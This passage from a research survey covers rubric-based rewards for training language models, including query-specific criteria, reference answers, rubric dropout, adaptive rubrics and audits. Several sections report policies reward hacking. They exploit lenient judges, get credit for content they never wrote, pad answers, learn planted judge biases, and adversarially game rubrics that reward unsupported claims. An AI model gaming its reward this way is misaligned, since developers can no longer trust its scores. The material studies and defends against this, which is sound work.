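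Whether to fix the criteria before reading the answers therefore depends on how often reading them reveals a real requirement and how often it produces a spurious one. Suppose that in 100 queries, real requirements found by reading the answers correct 5 verdicts and spurious ones spoil 8. Fixing the criteria first would then prevent 3 errors on balance. If the numbers were 8 and 5, it would cause 3. These figures are invented, and none of the experiments above measured both quantities on the same queries. The balance probably varies by task. A request with explicit constraints, such as a limit of 100 characters, already contains most of what is needed to write the criteria. For a eulogy or a short story, much of what makes an answer good may be qualities that nobody would think to list before reading it.

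A rubric writer can get some of the benefit of reading answers without seeing the ones under judgment. It could read several sample letters and fix its list of criteria before the judge reads A or B. If a sample included a forwarding address, the writer could require one in both letters. Shen and colleagues' rubrics based on sample answers did better than rubrics based on the request alone, although the samples may also have given away correct answers.

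Another option is to let the model propose a late criterion but accept it only if it passes a swap test. Suppose letter A has a forwarding address and the model adds "includes a forwarding address" as a criterion. We can move the address to letter B and ask for criteria again. If the model still lists the address, which now counts against A, it is probably responding to what the tenant needs. If the criterion disappears, the model was probably using it to support letter A.

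Neither option removes a bias that all the available answers encourage. If the policy in training wrote the sample letters and has begun to fill them with citations, the writer of the criteria may conclude that a good deposit letter cites the law. A swap test won't expose this mistake, because a model that really does overrate citations will list them as a criterion whichever letter contains them.

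## Training runs and stress tests: what models learn from case-by-case criteria

A judge that overrates citations does limited harm when it only compares two finished letters. During training, the policy writes more of whatever earned a high score, so the same fault could eventually fill every letter with citations. To find out which criteria make a better reward, researchers have to train models on them and then test those models with a different measure.

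### One policy, two kinds of criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on medical and science questions, about 20,000 of each. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. In one version, GPT-4o-mini judged every answer by the same four criteria: correctness, completeness, concision and practical usefulness. In others, it used criteria that a stronger model had written for each question from a reference answer.

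The policy trained on the generic list did worse, and in July 2025 Gunjal and colleagues concluded that effective training requires criteria for each question. But those criteria also gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, more information. For a patient with severe acidosis, one criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. The generic list requires only that an answer be correct, so it gave the judge no dose to check against.

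Another experiment separates the value of criteria from that of reference answers, but it leaves out the generic list. The researchers trained policies on prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote scoring criteria, and tested each policy on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations.

| What guided the judge in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
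| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written criteria, drawn from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written criteria | 34.8% |

Query-specific criteria raised the HealthBench score by 8.1 points without a reference answer, and a reference answer alone raised it by almost as much. Criteria drawn from a reference answer raised it by 12 points. That is less than the two separate gains combined, so criteria and reference answers probably supply some of the same information. HealthBench also scores answers with a checklist, so training on any checklist may have taught the policy to write answers that do well on checklists.

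Which model wrote the criteria mattered less in training than one might expect, given that small models' criteria had often failed to help judges compare finished answers. Without reference answers, training with criteria from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 31.9% for criteria from a 7-billion-parameter model. The errors caused by misleading criteria may partly cancel out over thousands of training questions.

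Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, made a more even comparison. They had a model turn web documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and about eleven weighted criteria. They trained copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model on these questions, each with a different reward, and tested them on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No criteria | General criteria | Query-specific criteria |
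|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 47.6 | 49.0 | 49.4 |
| GSM8K (math) | 86.0 | 86.1 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 33.5 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 62.2 | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| HealthBench | 44.4 | 46.0 | 41.5 |
| WritingBench | 38.8 | 39.2 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 34.2 | 45.7 | 54.9 |
| Average | 49.5 | 51.8 | 52.7 |

Query-specific criteria have the highest average, but their 0.9-point lead comes entirely from IFEval, which tests instructions about things like length, format and keywords. On the other six benchmarks, general criteria average 52.8 and query-specific criteria average 52.3. On HealthBench and WritingBench, query-specific criteria did worse than even a judge with no criteria.

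A fourth reward, based on similarity to the reference answer, reached 50.1 on HealthBench but only 10.5 on IFEval. An answer can closely resemble the reference and still break a word limit.

The HealthBench result conflicts with that of Gunjal and colleagues, possibly because Gunjal and colleagues trained on medical questions alone, while medicine made up about 14% of the questions in *ARES*. Li and colleagues suggest that broad criteria such as accuracy and clarity already work for some general assessments. They trained only one base model, so a difference of a point or less may not recur with another.

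*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) found a much larger advantage for query-specific criteria on a narrower task. Its 8-billion-parameter model reviews scientific papers by identifying a weakness and suggesting how to fix it. For each weakness, GPT-5.4 read two reference reviews and several sample answers from the model being trained, then wrote a rubric that stayed the same throughout training.

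| Reward | Accuracy of diagnosis | Diagnosis overall | Usefulness of suggestion | Suggestion overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| One fixed rubric | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Judge without a rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Rubric for each weakness | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

Training on the fixed rubric lowered three of the four scores, and a judge with no rubric did better on all four. A fixed rubric can require specific suggestions, but the judge can't learn from it which experiment a particular paper lacks.

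GPT-5.4 wrote these rubrics, scored the answers in training and judged the final comparison, so the table may partly reflect its preferences. People who compared the finished model with other review systems broadly agreed with GPT-5.4, but they didn't compare the four rewards.

These experiments favor query-specific criteria when important requirements vary between queries and someone can state them, as with a word limit or a missing experiment. For writing and general health advice, *ARES* suggests that a short general list can do as well or better. A deposit letter probably falls in between, because it needs both a deadline and a sensible tone. In most of these runs, the criteria writers also had reference answers, which developers often won't have.

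### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

A policy can earn a higher score because it writes better answers or because the judge makes mistakes in its favor. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) devised a way to separate these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with query-specific rubrics. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers to 300 test questions.

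Their exploitation rate covers only criteria that the training judge now marks as met but didn't at the previous checkpoint:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training judge has just begun to credit a deposit letter for "sets a deadline", with weight 3, and "states the sum", with weight 2. If all three panel models agree that the letter states the sum but sets no deadline, the exploitation rate is 3/5, or 60%.

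| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, false credit eventually made up most of the new credit in both domains. This rate probably understates the problem at any one checkpoint, because it counts a criterion as falsely credited only if the whole panel rejects it. The rise in the rate is harder to interpret, because once a policy stops improving, more of its "new" credit may come from random changes in a noisy judge's verdicts. That would raise the rate even if the policy had learned no new ways to exploit the judge.

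Other evidence suggests that the policy trained with the weak judge did get worse. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

The false credits fall into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that stated the sum when the criterion required both a sum and a deadline. In the second, the judge inferred something the answer never said. In the third, it accepted a related point instead of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in similar proportions for both.

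Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. Of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70%. When only generic statements were deleted as a check, the judges gave credit 93% and 95% of the time. Removing the required content therefore had an effect, but it usually didn't change the verdict.

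This kind of error removes much of the advantage of specific criteria. "Sets a deadline" is more precise than "be helpful", but training does little to teach a policy to set deadlines if responses without a deadline earn the same credit.

### Requirements that the rubric leaves out

A stronger judge doesn't solve the whole problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

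The panel rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues did not have people check the panel's preferences, so it may have penalized length too heavily.

The rubrics help explain the pattern, because about 90% of their total weight rewarded answers for containing something and only about 9% rewarded them for being correct or for avoiding something. It's easier to list what a good letter contains than every way a letter can go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues had tried to cover such mistakes with "pitfall" criteria, but removing these left the policy's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect a model has trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

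*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies adding up the criteria as another cause. A grader might give the deposit letter one point each for asking for the money, stating the sum, setting a deadline, giving the move-out date and thanking the landlord. A letter that does everything except ask for the money scores 4. A letter that does only the first three scores 3, although it is clearly better. If the first three criteria count only when a letter meets all of them, the scores become 2 and 3.

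In September 2026, the researchers tested this idea on a 4-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training, which added up the criteria, raised the model's score on HealthBench's query-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in a long text.

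| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Query-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing only how the judge combined the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it, so length alone was not the cause. No version returned to the original score of 54.1, which leaves much of the loss unexplained.

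Grouping also has a drawback, because judges often credit a compound criterion, such as "asks for the money, states the sum and sets a deadline", after finding only part of it. A developer could reduce this risk by having the judge check each part separately and a program combine the results.

The damage also depended on the type of task. Scores on the separate criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the trained policy's writing almost every time. In *ARES*, by contrast, query-specific criteria slightly lowered the writing score, but the two teams used different training questions and tests.

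Developers can test for this weakness before training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. Training on this reward would therefore encourage a policy to mention relevant items without discussing them, and would do little to discourage it from omitting important advice.

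### When the honest answer is that nobody knows

A rubric can also require something false. *ImpossibleRubrics* (September 2026) tests this with questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One asks for a single definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence contains no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospital patients, so an honest answer has to explain that the evidence doesn't support a definite number.

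Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this question that gave full credit on prevention to an answer of "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. This treats a lack of evidence as evidence that the drug doesn't work. An answer that gave 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. A better judge wouldn't have helped, because the judge applied the rubric correctly.

Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks. For each task, the researchers wrote a certificate that states which claims the evidence supports. Another model then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well on it. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if this answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as an honest one. The share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini.

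On 45 harder tasks, the share ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics that the researchers built from the certificates were never exploited on these tasks, which shows that the judge could apply a sound rubric. Developers may not be able to obtain one easily, though, since whoever writes from a certificate already knows the right answer. The researchers chose the 45 tasks because generated rubrics had failed on them, so the high rates don't describe ordinary queries.

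Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rates on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. The first two changes could be due to chance. The researchers didn't test whether the new rubrics had started to reward refusals on questions that do have answers.

All these rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers against the certificate. Given the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, Claude Opus 5 found 15 exploits (33%), Gemini 3.8 Flash found 30 (67%) and GPT-5.6 Sol found 34 (76%). The other two models confirmed all 15 of Opus 5's findings, but this doesn't prove the findings are right, because all three models relied on the same certificates.

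This study did not train a policy. The attacking model could read each rubric, while a policy in training receives only the scores. The results therefore show that many generated rubrics contain a weakness, but not how often a policy would find it.

### Criteria that change as the policy learns

If the policy starts to fill letters with irrelevant citations, a developer could add a criterion against them. Two projects from 2025 update criteria during training. OnlineRubrics draws new criteria from comparisons between pairs of answers, and DR Tulu uses evolving rubrics to train a model for research tasks. As Mahmoud and colleagues summarize the argument, criteria written before training can miss failures that appear only as the policy changes.

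Updating criteria is also risky, because an automatic system could adjust them to fit whatever the policy now tends to write, as some practitioners did in a study by Shankar and colleagues.

Fan and Yoon tried to prevent this in *MetaRubric* (October 2026) by revising the rubric only between stages of training. A revision may clarify the wording of a criterion but not change what the original rubric required. For example, if answers had earned credit for "considers the patient's location" just by mentioning that guidelines vary by region, the criterion might become "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts a revision only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to reference verdicts on separate cases and passes a review of its meaning.

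The system also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often:

new weight = base weight × exp(*τ*), where *τ* increases by *η* × (failure rate for this kind of criterion − average failure rate)

If *η* is 0.5 and the policy fails one kind of criterion 70% of the time, compared with 40% on average, *τ* increases by 0.15 and the weight by about 16%. Limits on *τ* keep an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one.

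Compared with ordinary training, *MetaRubric* raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test on medical research, by 6 to 20 points, and scores on the hard part of HealthBench by about 2.5 to 3 points. But Fan and Yoon also made the judge check for supporting evidence and added a separate reward for including key facts, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from changing the rubric.

Changing the criteria's weights can also make matters worse. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a method called POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that distinguish between the policy's current answers. A stronger judge scored the resulting policy at 27.0% late in training, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues suspect that the method put more pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

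Revising the criteria during training can therefore limit reward hacking if each revision corrects a real fault, but it also makes hacking harder to detect. Suppose the average letter scores 0.8 in the first stage and again in the third, after the criteria have been revised twice. The letters may have improved while the criteria became stricter, or they may have got worse while the criteria adapted to them. The exploitation rate has the same problem, because a criterion counts as newly credited only if the judge also applied it at the previous checkpoint.

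To tell the two cases apart, developers need to keep the old criteria and answers so that they can score new letters by the original rubric and old letters by the current one. They also need an outside test that never changes, such as the physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

### Are unpredictable criteria harder to exploit?

It seems plausible that a policy can't exploit criteria it can't foresee, and Almendares and Gilbert's model of law enforcement gives this idea some support.

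But a policy learns what tends to earn reward over thousands of queries, so it doesn't need to foresee the criteria for any particular letter. Suppose that citing statutes raises a letter's reward by 0.10 when the rubric includes legal support and lowers it by 0.02 otherwise, because the citations add clutter. Citing statutes then raises the average reward if more than one rubric in six includes legal support, and the policy can learn to do it in every letter.

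*Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) comes closest to testing whether unpredictability helps. At each training step, Yang and colleagues randomly removed some criteria from each query's rubric. During training, GPT-4o-mini scored all answers to the same query on the same remaining criteria, so their scores were comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, scored the policy on other benchmarks. The table gives Sonnet's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

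| Criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing criteria hardly changed the peak scores, but it slowed the later decline without stopping it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with about half the criteria removed. The benefit varied with the size of the policy. For a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, removing about half the criteria didn't change the average score late in training. Removing 60% made the 8-billion-parameter policy slightly worse than removing none.

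The training algorithm's rescaling may explain why the effect is limited. If the system removes each criterion with probability *f*, an answer's average lead over the others in its group shrinks to (1 − *f*) times its original size before rescaling. Rescaling largely cancels this, so the policy still learns in the same average direction. Random removal also adds noise, especially when an answer's lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. This should slow down narrow tricks more than broad improvements, although Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

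The noise helps less when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria reward legal detail and the system removes each one independently half of the time, a policy that adds legal detail still gains something seven times in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block, which improved the results further for every model size and both subjects. This is consistent with the policy having exploited recurring requirements, such as "well-organized", rather than the wording of single criteria.

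Yang and colleagues kept each query's full rubric and varied only which part counted, so none of this required a model to invent new criteria. Similarly, a tax authority can publish its rules and choose at random whom to audit. Developers could use the same method with a fixed public list of criteria. Scores would be harder for the policy to predict, but people would still know which criteria could apply.

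Training curves on unfamiliar questions give further evidence that policies learn general habits. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak judge's scores rose sharply on test questions that the policy had never trained on, while the panel's scores rose much less. The policy couldn't have learned the rubrics for those questions individually. In *Rubric Dropout*, the gap between the two judges also widened on HealthBench questions, whose rubrics came from physicians rather than the model that wrote the training rubrics. At least some of the habits therefore exploited the judge rather than the rubric writer.

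In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such weaknesses. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The bonus stayed the same even though the rubrics differed from query to query. A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs.

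The policy tended to exploit a judge's bias sooner when the favored feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. In the instruction-following runs, it began exploiting particular words around step 116 and self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, around step 478. This is worrying for deposit letters, because if better letters happen to cite the law more often, a judge's bias toward citations could be among the first things a policy learns to exploit, however much the criteria vary.

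Varying the whole rubric might give more protection than removing parts of it. *ImpossibleRubrics* offers some support for this, since on most of the hard tasks the attacker succeeded against some of Claude Opus 4.8's six rubrics and failed against others. But the attacker still succeeded 63% of the time on average. Because it wrote a new answer for each rubric, the study doesn't show how often one unsupported answer would beat all six.

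A direct test would be to train two copies of a policy on the same queries. Researchers would grade one copy with a fixed rubric for each query and the other with a new rubric each time the query came up, using one model to write all the rubrics. They would then score both copies with new rubrics from that model, rubrics from a different model and rubrics written by people. If new rubrics prevent exploitation, the second copy should do better than the first on all three. If it gains only on rubrics from the original model, it has learned patterns in that model's rubrics.

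## Designs in use: fixed principles combined with criteria for each query

A developer can publish a general list of principles before training and still let a model write specific criteria for each query. Several AI companies report doing something like this, and researchers have tested ways of tying these criteria to something more stable.

### What developers report

The Chinese company Moonshot described a mixed system in its July 2025 report on Kimi K2. On open-ended tasks, the model compared pairs of its own answers using three kinds of rubric. A core rubric covered qualities Moonshot wants in every answer, such as clarity and relevance. Prescriptive rubrics banned habits that might earn undeserved reward, such as opening with praise for the user. Human annotators wrote the third kind for particular types of instruction. Moonshot warned that the system might favor answers that sound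 confident even when a question is ambiguous. Using the same core rubric for every answer keeps judgments consistent, but a bias in that rubric can affect all of them.

DeepSeek's reports describe criteria that became more specific over time. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model judged its own answers to open-ended questions, and voting over six judgments raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%. The December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 describes a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt on general tasks. Shan and Shao report that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also combines rubrics with a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. A rubric for each prompt may be frozen, but that description doesn't show whether the writer had seen sample answers. Shan and Shao note that developers often document these practices only in part.

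The developers of GLM-5, another Chinese model, set criteria by type of task. For chat and role-playing, these include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over a long dialogue.

In OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, people write the specific criteria. In one conversation, a woman in labor at a rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. An answer earns 10 points for telling her that staff will arrange an urgent transfer, and loses 10 for recommending herbal steam for a fever. Its score is its net points divided by the maximum possible. HealthBench also groups its criteria under five broad headings, such as accuracy and completeness. It tests finished models, so it doesn't show how OpenAI trains its own.

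In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to rules, because rules can't cover every situation. It accepts that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to manipulate. It favors firm rules where mistakes would be very serious, where judgment may be unreliable, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation.

These conditions conflict for a reward model. One wrong verdict on a deposit letter does little harm, which favors judgment. But a policy in training exploits the reward model's weaknesses over thousands of queries, which favors rules. The constitution is mainly about how Claude should behave, although Anthropic says Claude also uses it to rank possible responses for training data.

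### General principles as a prior

Shan and Shao describe the link between general and specific criteria in terms of probability. A constitution acts as a prior, which sets how likely each criterion is to matter before anyone reads the query. The query changes these probabilities, and a rubric is either a sample from the updated distribution or a best guess at it.

Two possible criteria for the tenant's letter, which demands money, are "sets a deadline" and "cites the statute". Suppose that 20% of all the letters users request need a deadline (odds of 1 to 4) and 10% need a statute (odds of 1 to 9). If demands for money are 16 times as common among letters that need a deadline as among those that don't, the odds that the tenant's letter needs one rise to 16 to 4, a probability of 80%. If they are three times as common among letters that need a statute as among those that don't, the odds for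 a statute rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

Letter A sets a deadline and letter B cites the statute. Suppose a model includes each criterion in its rubric independently with these probabilities, and each criterion is worth one point.

| Criteria in the rubric | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline only | 60% | A wins |
| Both | 20% | Tie |
| Neither | 15% | Tie |
| Statute only | 5% | B wins |

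A single rubric picks A only 60% of the time. Averaged over many rubrics, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.25, so A wins reliably. Shan and Shao suggest that averaging would also make it harder for a policy to exploit one rubric's wording, but they say this hypothesis needs testing.

The same arithmetic helps with criteria that only the answers suggest. The citations in letter B are evidence that the tenant needs them only if the policy cites statutes more often when tenants need them. If it cites them twice as often in those cases, the odds rise from 1:3 to 2:3, which raises the probability from 25% to 40%. If the policy puts citations in every letter, the probability should stay at 25%. Training that rewards citations pushes the policy toward including them in every letter, so a response-aware writer has less and less reason to trust what the answers suggest.

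This is a useful way to think about the problem, but a language model with a constitution in its prompt doesn't calculate these odds. Shan and Shao acknowledge that real Bayesian guarantees would require explicit priors and calibrated uncertainty, which most systems lack. The prior can also be wrong. If a developer bans every criterion outside a published list, the banned criteria have a prior probability of zero, and no query can raise it.

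### Distilling many rubrics into one list

Auto-Rubric starts with criteria for single queries and turns them into a fixed list. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, describe the procedure:

- A model reads a query and two answers, knowing which one people preferred, and writes criteria that explain the preference.
- It applies the criteria. If they favor the wrong answer, it revises them, up to ten times.
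- A program turns each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning, then selects a varied set.
- When new comparisons stop adding much, the model organizes the criteria under five headings, each with several checks.

The program measures variety by a quantity called the coding rate. For a set of *n* criteria whose vectors form the columns of a matrix *E*, it is

½ ln det(*I* + *E*ᵀ*E* / (*ε*²*n*))

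With the researchers' setting of *ε* = 0.5 and vectors of length 1, one criterion has a coding rate of ½ ln 5, or 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to ½ ln 9, or 1.10. Adding "gives a date to pay by" to "sets a deadline" would therefore raise the rate only a little.

The process stopped after 70 comparisons. Xie and colleagues then repeated it five times with different samples, which produced five different lists. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-32B as a judge.

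| Benchmark | No rubric | Auto-Rubric (average of five lists) | Standard deviation across lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.0 | 93.8 | 0.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 |
| RM-Bench | 85.7 | 88.1 | 0.2 |
| JudgeBench | 75.7 | 80.7 | 0.3 |

The judge's average accuracy was nearly the same whichever list it used, but its individual verdicts may have changed with the list. A judge that is right 82% of the time with each of two lists could still reach different verdicts on up to 36% of comparisons. This matters less if a developer chooses one list and keeps using it.

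Auto-Rubric's selection of criteria also explains only part of the gain. On RewardBench 2, randomly selected criteria scored 79.1%, about halfway between the scores for no rubric and the full method. A hand-written prompt from another benchmark scored 83.2%, slightly above Auto-Rubric, but scored below it on the other three tests.

Auto-Rubric's criteria are predictable in that anyone can read them before training, and the judge can't tailor them to the answers it is judging. But each criterion began as an explanation of a known verdict, much like DeepSeek's hinted judgments. Selecting for variety could also favor an odd criterion because it is unlike the others.

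The drawback is a poorer fit to unusual queries. None of the five headings covers deadlines. One check is for "actionable next steps", which would help letter A, while the heading on comprehensive coverage might help letter B. The judge has to decide which matters more, so much of the case-by-case judgment remains but is no longer written down.

Xie and colleagues also used their judge for training. The judge labeled pairs of answers, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the winners. That model won 54.2% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, and 57.0% after an adjustment for length and style. A model trained with a leading scalar reward model fell from 55.1% to 50.3% after the same adjustment. This suggests that the list reduced the incentive to write long answers, at least in this experiment.

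### Retrieving rubrics from similar queries

*RubricRAG* keeps criteria specific to each query but bases them on rubrics for similar past queries. In the HealthBench experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model read the 20 most similar queries with their human-written rubrics before writing a rubric for the new query.

The researchers scored the same answers with the model's rubrics and with physicians' rubrics. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.43 when the model had no examples to 0.47 with random examples and 0.50 with examples retrieved for their similarity. It reached 0.55 when the model also skipped its written reasoning.

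With retrieval, the share of human-written criteria that had no close counterpart in the model's rubric also fell from 56% to 41%. But retrieval made the model's criteria more repetitive. For the woman in labor, the model's rubric gave 10 points for recommending a transfer and took away 10 for failing to emphasize it, so one requirement counted twice. The physicians' rubric has a similar overlap, so the model may have learned this partly from its examples.

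These results are evidence of better fidelity, but the researchers didn't test whether retrieval also makes criteria more consistent across similar queries. Their comparison of general and specific criteria is less informative. Judges with query-specific criteria were best at choosing a physician's answer over a bad one, but the bad answers came from a model told to follow rubrics for unrelated queries, so they would naturally fail the criteria for the actual query.

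Retrieving earlier rubrics can preserve their mistakes, as following precedent can in law. *RubricRAG* retrieves rubrics that people wrote, so the model's errors don't enter the library. Human-written rubrics are expensive, though, and a developer might save money by storing rubrics the model wrote, which could let its errors in.

Suppose the library starts with two rubrics for deposit letters, one of which includes "cites the statute". Each new rubric includes this criterion with a probability equal to the share of stored rubrics that have it, and then joins the library. The expected share stays at 50%, even if a model working without examples would include the criterion only 10% of the time. The actual share depends heavily on the first few rubrics added and is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%.

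In this example, consistency would improve because most tenants would eventually face similar demands, but those demands could be wrong. Nobody can appeal against a stored rubric, so the library needs another safeguard, such as storing only rubrics that people have checked or regularly comparing stored rubrics with new ones that the model writes without examples.

### Principles supplied from outside

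The user of a reward model can also choose the principle. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that receives a written principle along with the query and the answers. It reasons about how well each answer follows the principle, then scores and ranks the answers. A developer could supply "prefer letters that the reader can act on at once", and the model would have to infer that stating a deadline helps.

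Four language models ranked answers under 150 principles, and the researchers trained their model on the rankings that most of the four agreed on. On 50 new principles, the trained model ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the model it was built from and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. People checked the reference rankings, but GPT-4.1 had helped produce them, so its score may be too high.

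The developer can read the principle in advance, which should make the reward more predictable. Predictability also requires the model to follow the principle. Yu and colleagues measured how well it does this, but not how well people can forecast its scores. They also trained a policy on 2,000 safety prompts using a single principle, which was to refuse harmful requests gently without refusing safe ones. The trained policy wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests than before.

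In an outside test, *RLBFF* ran the model on JudgeBench and found its verdicts inconsistent. The model was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first, 65.1% when it came second, and only 62.6% in both orders. The order of the answers therefore decided whether the verdict was correct in 17% of comparisons, which limits how much a stable principle can help.

The *RLBFF* model avoids this by scoring each answer alone. It reads an answer and one principle, then predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle. The reward is ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no"). If the model gives "yes" a 90% probability, the reward is ln 9, or about 2.2.

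The same researchers tested whether varying the principle helps. Their faster model scored 76.3% on JudgeBench with a principle chosen to suit each category of question, and 70.9% with "accuracy of information" as the principle for every question. This supports matching the principle to the type of task, although people chose the principles knowing the benchmark's categories. In ordinary use, someone still has to choose the principle for each type of query, and a poor choice will affect every answer judged by it.

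### Auditing criteria before reuse

It makes sense to test criteria before reusing them. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure, developed at Amazon, that extracts criteria from 1,000 human preferences, merges criteria with the same meaning and keeps about 20. The procedure then audits the list for clear wording, reliability, agreement with human preferences and resistance to exploitation. The audit also works on other lists of criteria.

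To test how well a criterion resists gaming, one model reads it and writes an answer meant to score well while violating its purpose. A judge scores the answer from 0 to 10. If the answer scores 7 or more, another model, which isn't shown the score, checks whether it violates the criterion. The researchers tried 500 such attacks on each criterion.

When the audit finds a fault, the developer can drop criteria, such as brevity, that often separate two answers but don't reliably favor the one people preferred. The developer can also rewrite criteria that attacks have beaten, for example by adding a condition for when they apply, and accept the change only if judges still agree about as often as before.

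The audit also covered lists from other methods, including Auto-Rubric and AgentEval, which derives a few criteria from a description of the task.

| List of criteria | Accuracy | Agreement between judges (1 = perfect) | Winner changed on repetition | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 68.2% | 0.58 | 28.1% | 33.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 68.7% | 0.32 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| *PReMISE*, before repair | 65.0% | 0.53 | 26.3% | 46.4% |
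| *PReMISE*, selected by preference | 68.6% | 0.50 | 24.1% | 43.2% |
| *PReMISE*, rewritten against attacks | 64.9% | 0.52 | 27.4% | 36.0% |

No list did best on every measure. With Auto-Rubric's list, a judge rarely changed its verdict, but different judges often disagreed. The list's criteria applied to only 3% of prompts in a related test, which may have left few opportunities for a verdict to change or an attack to succeed. Of the two repairs, selecting by preference raised accuracy by 3.6 points but barely reduced successful attacks, while rewriting reduced successful attacks but barely raised accuracy.

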